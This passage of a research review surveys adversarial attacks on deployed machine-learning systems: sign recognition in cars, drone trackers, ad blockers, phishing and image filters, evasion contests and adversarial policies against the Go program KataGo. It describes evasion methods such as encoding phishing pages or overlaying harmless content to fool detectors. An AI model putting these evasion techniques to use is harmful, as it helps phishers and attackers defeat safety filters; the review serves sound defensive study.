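In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers that looked like graffiti on road signs and made a sign classifier give specific wrong answers, according to *SwitchPatch* (2025). They tested only the classifier, not a car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the system in real driving, although the attackers had no access to the model's internals.

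*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports a broader test, in which published attacks on four commercial cars mostly failed. Two of 30 combinations succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of the attacks came from Eykholt's group, but it was a later design for hiding signs from object detectors, not the original stickers. The researchers informed the carmakers.

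#### Why the academic success rates did not carry over

The main reason is probably that three of the four cars keep a stop sign in memory once they have recognised it, even if the camera loses it in later frames. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the model in every frame where it might otherwise recognise the sign.

Suppose an attack hides a sign in 95% of frames, and the car gets 20 looks at it. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout would be

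0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Neighbouring frames in real video look alike, so they aren't independent, but the model's answers can still vary a lot between them. When Evtimov and colleagues tested physical attacks on video, the attacks came very close to their goal on some frames and missed it completely on others.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car resisted the attacks without it. The attacks were developed on academic models, so they may have transferred poorly to the models in the cars.

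#### Making a sign appear

Sign memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. One mistaken frame may then be enough. If a picture fools the model in only 10% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Earlier attacks with projectors needed no gradients. Evtimov and colleagues describe how researchers made a car stop or leave its lane by projecting images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road. *SwitchPatch* reports that images shown for a split second fooled systems from Tesla and Mobileye.

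Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that people would take for a logo or graffiti but a sign-recognition model takes for a traffic sign. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. These pictures are less conspicuous than a counterfeit sign, which is obvious to other drivers and the police. Attacks that hide a real sign from a camera are less useful to an attacker, because knocking the sign over is easier.

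The team developed the pictures with full access to one model and then tested them on others. The pictures succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels. They also succeeded in 97% of tests on the sign-recognition systems of cars from two leading brands, whose models the team couldn't inspect, with ten runs per scenario. The 97% measures how often the systems recognised a false sign. Braking was tested only on a simulated self-driving car, which made an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

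The 97% and 6.67% figures are consistent because the tests used different attacks and had different goals. The pictures are also unrestricted attacks, so a model's accuracy under small L∞ changes is a poor predictor of how it will handle them.

### Drones that follow a person

Some camera drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that draws such drones towards the person holding the umbrella. The holder can then catch the drone with a net or make it crash. The attacker may have a good reason, since stalkers also use these drones.

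The drone judges distance by the size of the box that its tracking model draws around the person. A smaller box suggests that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size. The pattern makes the model draw the box too small. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so if the model always draws the box at a fraction *k* of its proper size, a drone set to stay at distance *d* will settle at

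new distance = *k* × *d*

If the box is half its proper size, a drone that should stay ten metres away approaches to five. The attack can work even when the model still detects and recognises the person, but the error must stay in the same direction for long enough, so Xie and colleagues designed the pattern to keep working as the drone approached.

With full access to the tracking model, the researchers drew in a home-built drone on every attempt. They then tested the umbrella on three products whose models they couldn't inspect: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. All three came closer, and demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed. This is good evidence that the attack can work on commercial drones, but the 100% success rate applies only to the home-built one.

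### Ad blockers

A visual ad blocker has few other safeguards to catch its mistakes. It runs in the user's browser, and advertisers and site owners can study their own copy and control much of its input. Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual ad detectors. Some came from working software, including Ad-Highlighter, a browser extension that looks for the small AdChoices logo on many adverts, and Percival, which classifies images inside a modified browser. Adblock Plus had not released its Sentinel detector, so the team trained a network of the same design to find adverts in a screenshot of the whole page.

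| Detector | Change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-Highlighter's image matching | Up to three blank rows or columns added to the logo | 100% |
| Percival | An L∞ change to the advert of at most 2/255 | 100% |
| Sentinel-like network, attacked by a site owner | A nearly transparent pattern over the whole page | 100% |
| Sentinel-like network, attacked by an advertising network | One L∞ pattern of at most 4/255 for all adverts on a news site | 95% |

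The paper's text gives 100% for the last attack as well. The test set for that site had only 20 screenshots, so a single screenshot may account for the discrepancy.

Ad-Highlighter's image matching is designed to tolerate small changes in pixel values. The blank rows and columns instead shift the logo slightly. Like the one-pixel shift of a photograph, this is invisible to a reader but exceeds any usual Lp budget.

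Site owners and advertising networks each control only part of the page, and neither knows exactly what the other will put there, so the team searched for a single pattern that worked on many pages at once. They optimised the site owner's pattern, which any site could reuse, on 200 screenshots of news pages. It then hid every advert on 20 other pages.

#### Using the blocker against its own users

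A fooled ad blocker can do more harm than missing adverts, because it can edit anything on the page. Browsers normally stop content from one source from tampering with content from another, but ad blockers are exempt. The Sentinel-like network takes the whole screenshot as input, so a picture in one place can change what it detects in another. Tramèr and colleagues made a picture that one Facebook user could post to make the blocker hide a different user's post.

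Ad-Highlighter had a related weakness. It followed links labelled "Sponsored" to check whether they led to Facebook's advertising policy, so an attacker's post could have made other users' browsers request a page the attacker chose. The attack failed by luck, because Facebook redirects links through a safety check and Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow the redirection.

Abstaining doesn't help, because the blocker must still either show or hide the item, and attackers can exploit both. The blocker's developers also can't keep up by retraining it, because retraining takes far more effort than a site owner needs to create a new pattern.

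The same kind of detector is less exposed to attack when it doesn't run in the user's browser. *AutoFR* (2022) describes a program that writes ordinary filter rules and uses Ad-Highlighter to check whether each rule has removed the adverts from a page. An advertiser who fools the detector can delay a new rule, but can't use the detector to hide a stranger's post from a user.

### When the rest of the system helps

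Success rates against a model and against a product can differ in either direction.

| Attack | Against models | Against products |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting attachments | 90% of files with 13 bytes | One test file delivered by Gmail |
| Published attacks on traffic signs | 51.6% | 6.67% on four cars |
| Pictures that models mistake for signs | 83.3% | 97% on two brands of car |
| Altered adverts against Percival | 100% | Worked on a test page in the modified browser |

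The rest of a system can compensate for a model's mistake if it has evidence that the attack hasn't affected, such as earlier frames of the same sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment in which an attack made a model miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracked objects and planned ahead. It also cites an attack on automated lane-keeping in which patches on the road made a car leave its lane before the driver, who was the backup, could have reacted.

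Extra evidence helps little if the attacker controls it too. For example, a file name ending in .pdf overrides Magika's mistake, but an attacker who sends the file also chooses its name.

Other parts make a mistake worse by acting on it without a check. A small error in a box moves the drone several metres, and the ad blocker acts on wrong answers with control over the whole page. In their review of deployed systems at Microsoft, Evtimov and colleagues often found the weakness in the code that combined several models' answers, which making each model more accurate doesn't fix. If one model lets an invalid input through, the next receives something its designers never planned for, and its behaviour may reveal information that helps the attacker.

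A part that absorbs one attack can also amplify another. Sign memory does both, and a carmaker can't adjust it to suit every case. Take the earlier example, with 20 independent frames, and suppose the car accepts a sign only after recognising it in a minimum number of them:

| Frames needed to accept a sign | Real sign stays hidden (attack works in 95% of frames) | False sign accepted (attack works in 10% of frames) |
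|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 32% |

Requiring a sign to be detected in three frames blocks most false signs but lets the hiding attack succeed nearly every time. A better threshold can't remove this tradeoff, so the car needs another source of information. Evtimov and colleagues suggest treating detections that change erratically from frame to frame as possible evidence of an attack, and combining the camera with other sensors.

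## Records of real attacks and surveys of practitioners

Researchers staged the attacks on Gmail, cars and drones, and those tests show what an attacker could do. Evidence of real attacks by criminals comes from security companies' data, lists of incidents and surveys of people who build machine-learning systems. This evidence is incomplete because criminals hide their methods and companies seldom publish their failures.

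### Phishing pages that a commercial detector was unsure about

In July 2022, researchers and industry practitioners met at Dagstuhl, Germany, for a seminar on the security of machine learning. Some of the industry guests repeatedly said that "real attackers guess." To check this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or from gradients. They also obtained data from a well-known security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand.

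*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. The detector compares a page's appearance with the websites of the brands it tracks. If the page strongly resembles a brand's site but isn't that site, the detector blocks it. If the page resembles none of them, the detector treats it as harmless. If the resemblance is somewhere in between, the user sees the page, and the detector queues a copy for staff to inspect.

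The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the failures to "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted. They then examined a small subset of the remaining pages, and released screenshots of 100 evasive pages. These pages used low-effort tricks that are decades old, such as changing the style of a company's name or stretching its logo. Anyone can see these changes, and the team found no sign that any attacker had used gradients.

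This is good evidence that old tricks still work against deep learning, but the queue is a poor place to look for gradient attacks. A page that fools the detector completely gets a low score and never enters the queue, and a well-made gradient attack would aim for such a score. The reviewers also judged the pages by eye and could easily have missed a tiny perturbation. Finding no gradient attacks in a random sample of 100 would put their share below about 3%, with 95% confidence, if the reviewers could recognise every one. They couldn't, so the true limit is higher. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they want better methods for finding traces of adversarial examples after an attack.

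It is also unclear how many of these phishers were trying to fool a model, since someone who copies a logo carelessly may stretch it by accident. Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from their company's queue were poorly made, although the best ones deceived most participants in their study, including IT experts.

### Six thousand misses sorted by hand

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, used a much larger collection of 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands, filtered from phishing addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. They ran seven detectors from the research literature on these pages, then examined by hand 1,000 randomly chosen misses from each of six detectors.

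Four of the six detectors work mainly by recognising logos. Their misses divide as follows:

| Detector | Logo looked like the real one | Logo or page visibly changed | Most common visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 44.5% | 55.5% | Outdated logo (15.4%) |
| Phishpedia | 26.4% | 73.6% | Outdated logo (19.4%) |
| PhishZoo | 64.9% | 35.1% | Text added to the picture (7.9%) |
| Involution | 24.0% | 76.0% | Text added to the picture (15.3%) |

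Visible changes account for about 60% of the 4,000 misses. Besides the changes in the table, phishers often combined the logo with another, removed it, or changed its colours or background.

A phisher may use an outdated logo simply because they copied an old page, rather than to evade detection. Much of Phishpedia's apparent weakness to evasion came from its incomplete list of reference logos. When Ji and colleagues added more versions of each logo, it caught 88.0% of the pages that imitated brands it knew, up from 74.5%.

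The other 40% of misses could include subtle manipulation. Phishpedia flags a logo if its similarity to a known one reaches 0.83. Ji and colleagues examined 206 lookalike logos more closely and found that 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. They suggest that attackers may be tuning images to stay below such thresholds. The evidence for this is weak, because the range is wide and a missed logo that resembles the original would probably score fairly close to the threshold anyway. The team couldn't measure the changes directly because they didn't know which original image each phisher had started from. Phishers also had little reason to tune images against Phishpedia, a research system.

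The team's crawler could open only 6.1 million of the 15.7 million reported addresses, partly because some pages had already gone offline, so the sample probably favours pages that stayed online longer.

#### Why a phisher might not bother with gradients

Ji and colleagues also made their own altered pages from the websites of 110 brands and gave them imitation web addresses. Phishpedia caught 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos. A PGD perturbation of the logo reduced this to 58.3%. Changing the logo's capital letters reduced it to 35.6%, and removing the logo reduced it to 11.4%.

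A gradient attack tailored to the whole detector might be more effective than this one. But a phisher who can get past Phishpedia nearly nine times in ten by deleting a logo has little reason to develop one. The main drawback of deleting the logo is that the page may look less convincing to the victim.

### Pages that hide from the detector

Many phishers leave the picture alone and change what the detector gets to read. Abuadbba, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation*, studied about 13,000 pages that people had reported to PhishTank, a public list, in June 2020. The pages imitated Facebook, PayPal, Google, Microsoft, eBay and Amazon. The team identified five reasons why detectors miss such pages:

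- **Respectable hosting.** The page sits on a legitimate service such as Google Sites, so its web address looks harmless. This was true of 51.6% of the fake Facebook pages and of 32% to 40% of those for the other brands.
- **Familiar structure.** The service's template gives the page's code nearly the same structure as that of innocent pages on the same service. Depending on the brand, 12% to 24% of the pages had this property.
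- **Delayed content.** The page contains almost nothing until a script runs in the victim's browser and produces the fake login form. Between 8% and 20% of the pages did this.
- **Unusual requests.** The page asks for identity documents, while many detectors look for password and credit-card fields. This was less common.
- **A test for humans.** The page shows only a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and the phishing content appears after a person solves it.

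The scripts and puzzles give the detector a different input from the one the victim sees. A more robust classifier won't help with these pages, because its input contains nothing suspicious. Abuadbba and colleagues instead built a detector that reads the page after the browser has rendered it. It also uses outside records that phishers can't easily alter, such as the web address's registration date.

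The percentages measure how common each property was among reported pages, not how often it defeated a detector. Some phishers may also have had other motives, such as saving money by using a free hosting service.

### Altered images on social media

Illicit advertisers put contact details on sexual images to promote gambling sites, unlicensed pharmacies and similar businesses. Social networks filter for such images, so the advertisers alter them to avoid detection. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) searched about 4.04 million images from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum platform, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, and found more than 4,000 altered advertisements.

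The advertisers blurred the images, added noise or texture, or converted them to grey to defeat filters that detect skin colours. These changes are easy to see, but the intended audience, like the viewers of a pirated boxing match, doesn't mind them.

In the test, 35.6% of the altered images got past all four filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. The team counted only images that got past at least one filter, so the share of all such advertisements that would pass every filter is lower.

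The advertisers' images had to include contact details and leave some sexual content recognisable, so the team's program, Malèna, picked out images with text or a QR code, isolated each person in the picture and examined only that region. In a test, it found 85% of the altered images, and 91% of the images it flagged were flagged correctly.

But Malèna could only find images that its own classifier recognised, so it would miss any image in which an advertiser had used a nearly invisible perturbation that also fooled Malèna. The study provides strong evidence that visible changes worked in practice, but little evidence about whether anyone was using invisible ones.

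The advertisers put much effort into distribution. One campaign used 1,325 images. More than 3,500 accounts across the two sites posted altered advertisements, and attackers had taken over 1,676 of them from legitimate users. Blurring an image does nothing to hide how accounts behave, so a filter that also examined this behaviour would have had plenty of evidence.

### What access outsiders have

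Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who worked with machine learning what outsiders could do with their systems. They recruited these unpaid participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online groups for practitioners. About half of the participants said they had models in production.

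The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but gave them neither the weights nor the training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the outputs. A quarter of respondents left at least one of these questions blank.

Only 4.1%, or about eleven people, described a system on which an outsider could carry out a white-box evasion attack. For black-box attacks, the figure was 34.6%.

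Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that eleven published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
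| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few companies set their limit at the number of queries that most of the attacks needed, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. In total, 24.1% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries. ECLIPSE, the attack on uploaded pictures, needed a median of 8,125 queries, which would typically fit within the limits of between 16.7% and 24.1% of these systems.

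Black-box attacks can fail even when the attacker has enough queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) finds them less effective against real cloud services than in earlier published results, which report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in earlier experiments.

The survey also covered attacks that corrupt training data, copy models or extract private information. Grosse and colleagues found some systems in which each of the six attacks they studied was possible. They concluded that the usual threat models are realistic for some systems but often overstate the attacker's access.

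The percentages are rough because respondents chose to take part, more than three quarters of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America, and the totals include people who skipped a question. Each answer also counts equally, however many people use the system, so Gmail's attachment scanner, whose file-type model Google had published, would have been one answer among 271.

The 4.1% may also understate how useful gradients are to attackers. Nearly half the respondents said they took models from other organisations and trained them further. If the original model is public, an attacker can develop an attack on it and hope that the attack transfers to the further-trained version.

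### Whether companies need robust models

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies and found that only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites this survey and argues that most companies are right not to do so. It adds that most practitioners are unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, so the companies' lack of interest isn't an informed judgment that the risk is low.

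#### Eight supposed real-world cases

The published version of the article, from 2025, reviews eight cases that other people had described as real or practical attacks. Most come from ATLAS, a list kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The cases are quite different from one another:

- Academics demonstrated three of the attacks. They copied a translation model, defeated face recognition with a sticker on a hat, and fooled a system that identifies speakers by voice.
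- Outsiders exposed three weaknesses without any confirmed criminal use. They concerned Cylance's antivirus software, Proofpoint's spam filter and a face-recognition company that had left its code and training data open to anyone.
- Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which involved no attack on a model.
- Criminals defeated the face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office.

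In the tax case, the criminals stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would. They then issued invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million. This was the only one of the eight cases in which criminals fooled a working model. Any convincing video of the right face would do, so they weren't limited to small changes to a given picture, and training on small L∞ changes would probably not have stopped them. Raff and colleagues recommend either checking fingerprints or registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

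The review can't show how often attackers use simple methods because it excludes attacks carried out without machine-learning tools, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages. It also excludes cases with no second source and, like any such list, can't include incidents that companies never disclosed.

Even so, Raff and colleagues see a use for robust models. In the Cylance case, researchers found that they could disguise malware by adding text from programs the product treated as safe. Anyone could buy the product and take it apart, so Cylance could not hide the model, and Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies. They also recommend it for governments, for banks, and for companies whose models other businesses build into their products.

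#### Working out when robustness pays

Raff and colleagues support their advice with a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that a company gives up by using a robust model. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes only if

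z < A × p

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs from attackers, the company can afford to lose at most 0.95 points.

This is Goodfellow's threshold from the debate about small perturbations, calculated for the largest gain a robust model could offer. Measured gains against visible attacks are far smaller. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, L∞ training at 8/255 lowered a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by 21.6 points and raised its average accuracy under eight visible attacks by 8.4 points. With those figures, the training raises overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than 21.6/(21.6 + 8.4), or 72%, of the inputs.

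The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. A bank may recover a loan that it approved by accident, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a missed attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, and robust training loses *a* points on ordinary inputs and gains *b* on attacked ones, it pays when

p/(1 − p) > a/(k × b)

At *k* = 100, the 72% falls to about 2.5%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can differ by orders of magnitude, so their general advice depends heavily on figures each company must find for itself. They probably also overstate how much computation training takes. They estimate 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount, while Bartoldson and colleagues count about nine times for a standard ten-step attack.

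To estimate p, a company could follow one of their proposals and have people carefully check a random sample of the model's predictions. If the reviewers examine 300 and find no attack, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its inputs are attacks of a kind they would recognise. To get below 0.1%, they would have to examine about 3,000 and find none. An attack that nobody can see would escape this check too.

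Other proposals make attacks harder to carry out. A service can ask for a credit card before it answers queries, or retrain its model regularly so that an attack developed on the old version is less likely to work. The defender doesn't need to know how an attacker will change the input, so these measures are useful against unforeseen attacks.

### What attacks cost, and what AI agents may change

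Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by counting its queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. An attack that needs few queries can still take people a long time. In an evasion contest that the same team analysed, the entrants who used the fewest queries were the last to submit a solution.

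The system around the model also makes attacks harder. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, block attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The response is also delayed, and some systems give attackers no usable response at all. A spammer who can't tell which message triggered the filter, or whether a model was involved, will have trouble estimating a gradient from the results.

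Attackers may avoid gradient-based attacks because easier methods work, but that could change as defenders block those methods. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. The attack on Gmail's attachment scanner may be an early example of this shift.

Better optimisation methods may make little difference to criminals. According to a practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, computing an adversarial example is less expensive than building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on all of them. AI agents can now do much of that software engineering.

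The best recent evidence on agents concerns ordinary hacking, not attacks on classifiers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said they exploited no new weaknesses.

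Richard Horne, the agency's head, had made a similar point three weeks earlier. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports him saying that the danger came from the scale at which attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses. The agency used stronger language in December, when the title of a new post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), referred to a change in capability and not only in cost.

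For attacks on classifiers, the effect depends on which preparation times fall most. Suppose a visible trick takes two hours to prepare and works 20% of the time, while a gradient attack takes sixty hours and works 90% of the time.

| | Hours of work per success, visible trick | Hours of work per success, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 10 | 67 |
| Agents cut all the work to a tenth | 1 | 6.7 |
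| Agents cut the trick to a tenth and the gradient attack to a hundredth | 1 | 0.67 |

If agents reduce the work of every kind of attack by the same factor, attackers will keep using the visible trick and use it ten times as often. The NCSC's November statement fits this pattern. Attackers would switch to gradient-based attacks only if agents saved much more of the specialised work those attacks require, or if a criminal could build one tool and reuse it on hundreds of pages before defenders learned to recognise its output.

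A defender's query limits still apply to agents, but agents may be able to open new accounts faster than a person could, so checks on new accounts become more important.

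## Contests and red-team trials that allow any input

Field records cover only the attacks that criminals tried and someone noticed. Contests and trials by red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission, give people a reason to look harder. The defender commits to a system first, and attackers may then submit any input that meets the stated goal. The organisers judge the outcome, such as a wrong label or a won game, and ignore how far the input is from any original.

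Other contests kept some of the older rules. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track* (2018) scored attackers by the median L2 size of their changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a final stage in which people scored the altered photographs for meaning and visual quality. Entrants could make large changes, but only to the organisers' photographs.

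### Birds and bicycles

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers don't need a starting picture. The model only has to tell birds from bicycles. People find this easy, and ordinary models can get every normal photograph right, but no simple hand-written program could do it. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explains that an attacker may photograph a bird, render one in 3D, edit several pictures together or use a generative model.

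The model labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. It may abstain on anything an attacker sends, but it must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, so a model that always abstains can't enter. An attacker breaks the defence by finding one valid picture that the model confidently mislabels.

People have to decide the correct label, because there is no original picture to take it from. At least three reviewers examine each submission, and it counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must be complete, unobstructed and at least half the size of the picture. Toys and paintings don't count, but photorealistic renderings do. These rules favour the defender, because a real attacker could use a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car.

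Attackers get the defence's code and weights, and each team may submit ten pictures a day. The organisers planned to publish the attacks weekly and pay a small prize to the first team that broke a selected defence. Half the prize pool would go to the first selected defence that remained unbroken for 90 days.

Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. The figures below show each model's accuracy on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about.

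| Model | Clean pictures | Rotations and shifts | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, no defence | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues stopped both pixel attacks completely with a "defence" that adds random noise to the picture and reports only the winning class. This hides the information those attacks need without making the model any more robust.

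The full contest was meant to be the harder test. In April 2020 the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch. The contest's code page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still lists the launch as in preparation and includes only warm-up results. The code had not changed since September 2020 when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked it in October 2024. The contest therefore produced a careful set of rules, but no published result for any defence under 90 days of open attack.

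### Phishing pages in an evasion contest

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition had reached its fourth year by 2022. According to MRG Effitas (2021), defenders in the malware part of the 2021 contest submitted detectors in June and July, and attackers then had six weeks to evade them.

The same contest had a phishing track, for which the security company CUJO AI built the detectors. Under the rules in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), entrants received ten phishing pages and faced seven detectors, each designed to be harder to evade than the last. They could rewrite a page's code however they liked, as long as the page looked exactly the same in a browser. They earned a point for each page to which a detector gave a phishing probability below 10%, up to 70 points across all the detectors. Ties went to whoever had queried the detectors less.

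| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

Submitting a complete solution took 70 queries, and the winners needed only 250 more to develop theirs. Nearly a quarter of the systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for any of the top three methods.

The detectors read only the page's code, and the leading entrants exploited this. The winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, encoded each phishing page as a block of meaningless-looking characters and added text from the Bible to make the overall mix of characters look more natural. The victim's browser then decoded the page. The third-placed entrant, who was the first to submit a solution, hid the encoded page inside the code of Adobe's home page. Apruzzese and colleagues note that both relied on their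 knowledge of how web pages work.

An Lp budget would not cover this attack, because it changes almost all of the detector's input while the victim sees no change. Real phishers exploit the same difference between a page's code and its display when they delay the page's content until a script runs.

For 2022, the organisers opened each page in a browser, extracted the structure the browser built from it, and trained some of the detectors on that structure. In *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (Gao, Ampel and Samtani, 2024), the previous year's approach still beat two of the eight detectors on all ten pages, scoring 20 points out of 80, although CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the earlier attempts no longer worked.

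They then found a method that needed no script. The page loads harmless content and covers it with the phishing page, so the detector reads both but the victim sees only the phishing page. The choice of harmless site made a large difference. Of the ten sites they tried on the first phishing page, only Pinterest got the page past all eight detectors. With Pinterest, 67 of the 80 scores fell below the threshold, but four of the pages no longer displayed exactly as before. The entry earned 46 points and third place.

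Retraining therefore stopped most uses of the old trick but not a new version of the same idea. The success rates are weaker evidence about commercial products, because CUJO AI built these detectors only for the contest and they had no access to information such as a page's hosting history or user reports.

The 2022 contest also had a face-recognition track, in which entrants altered pictures of ten celebrities so that a model would identify each celebrity as each of the other nine. The organisers showed how similar each altered picture was to the original, but this score didn't affect the result, so entrants could make changes as visible as they liked. Queries were unlimited, and entrants made 891,640 in this track and 78,214 in the phishing track. The winner of the face track made more queries than anyone else in it, but the winner of the phishing track did not. This fits the previous year's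 result, in which knowledge of web pages helped more than queries.

### Beating a Go program without playing well

Unlike the phishing contest, the board game Go needs no rule about what victims see, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the final score determines the winner. Go programs should also be unusually hard to attack, because they play far better than any human and learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training.

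Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network with look-ahead search. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

The attacker could ask KataGo's network for its output on any position but could not read its weights. Training worked like this:

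1. Start with a network that knows nothing about Go.
2. Have it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the adversary on its own moves only, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo or give KataGo more search.

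The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 20.4 days of training on one graphics processor. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a simple rule against early passing.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

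The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but a Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

#### Defended programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, a new version of the adversary won 47% of games against a KataGo network that had trained this way for five months.

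Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For the first, they had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's usual kind of network with a vision transformer to find out whether the network design caused the weakness. The table gives the results of new or retrained adversaries, and its last column compares the adversary's total training with the program's, in GPU-days.

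| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
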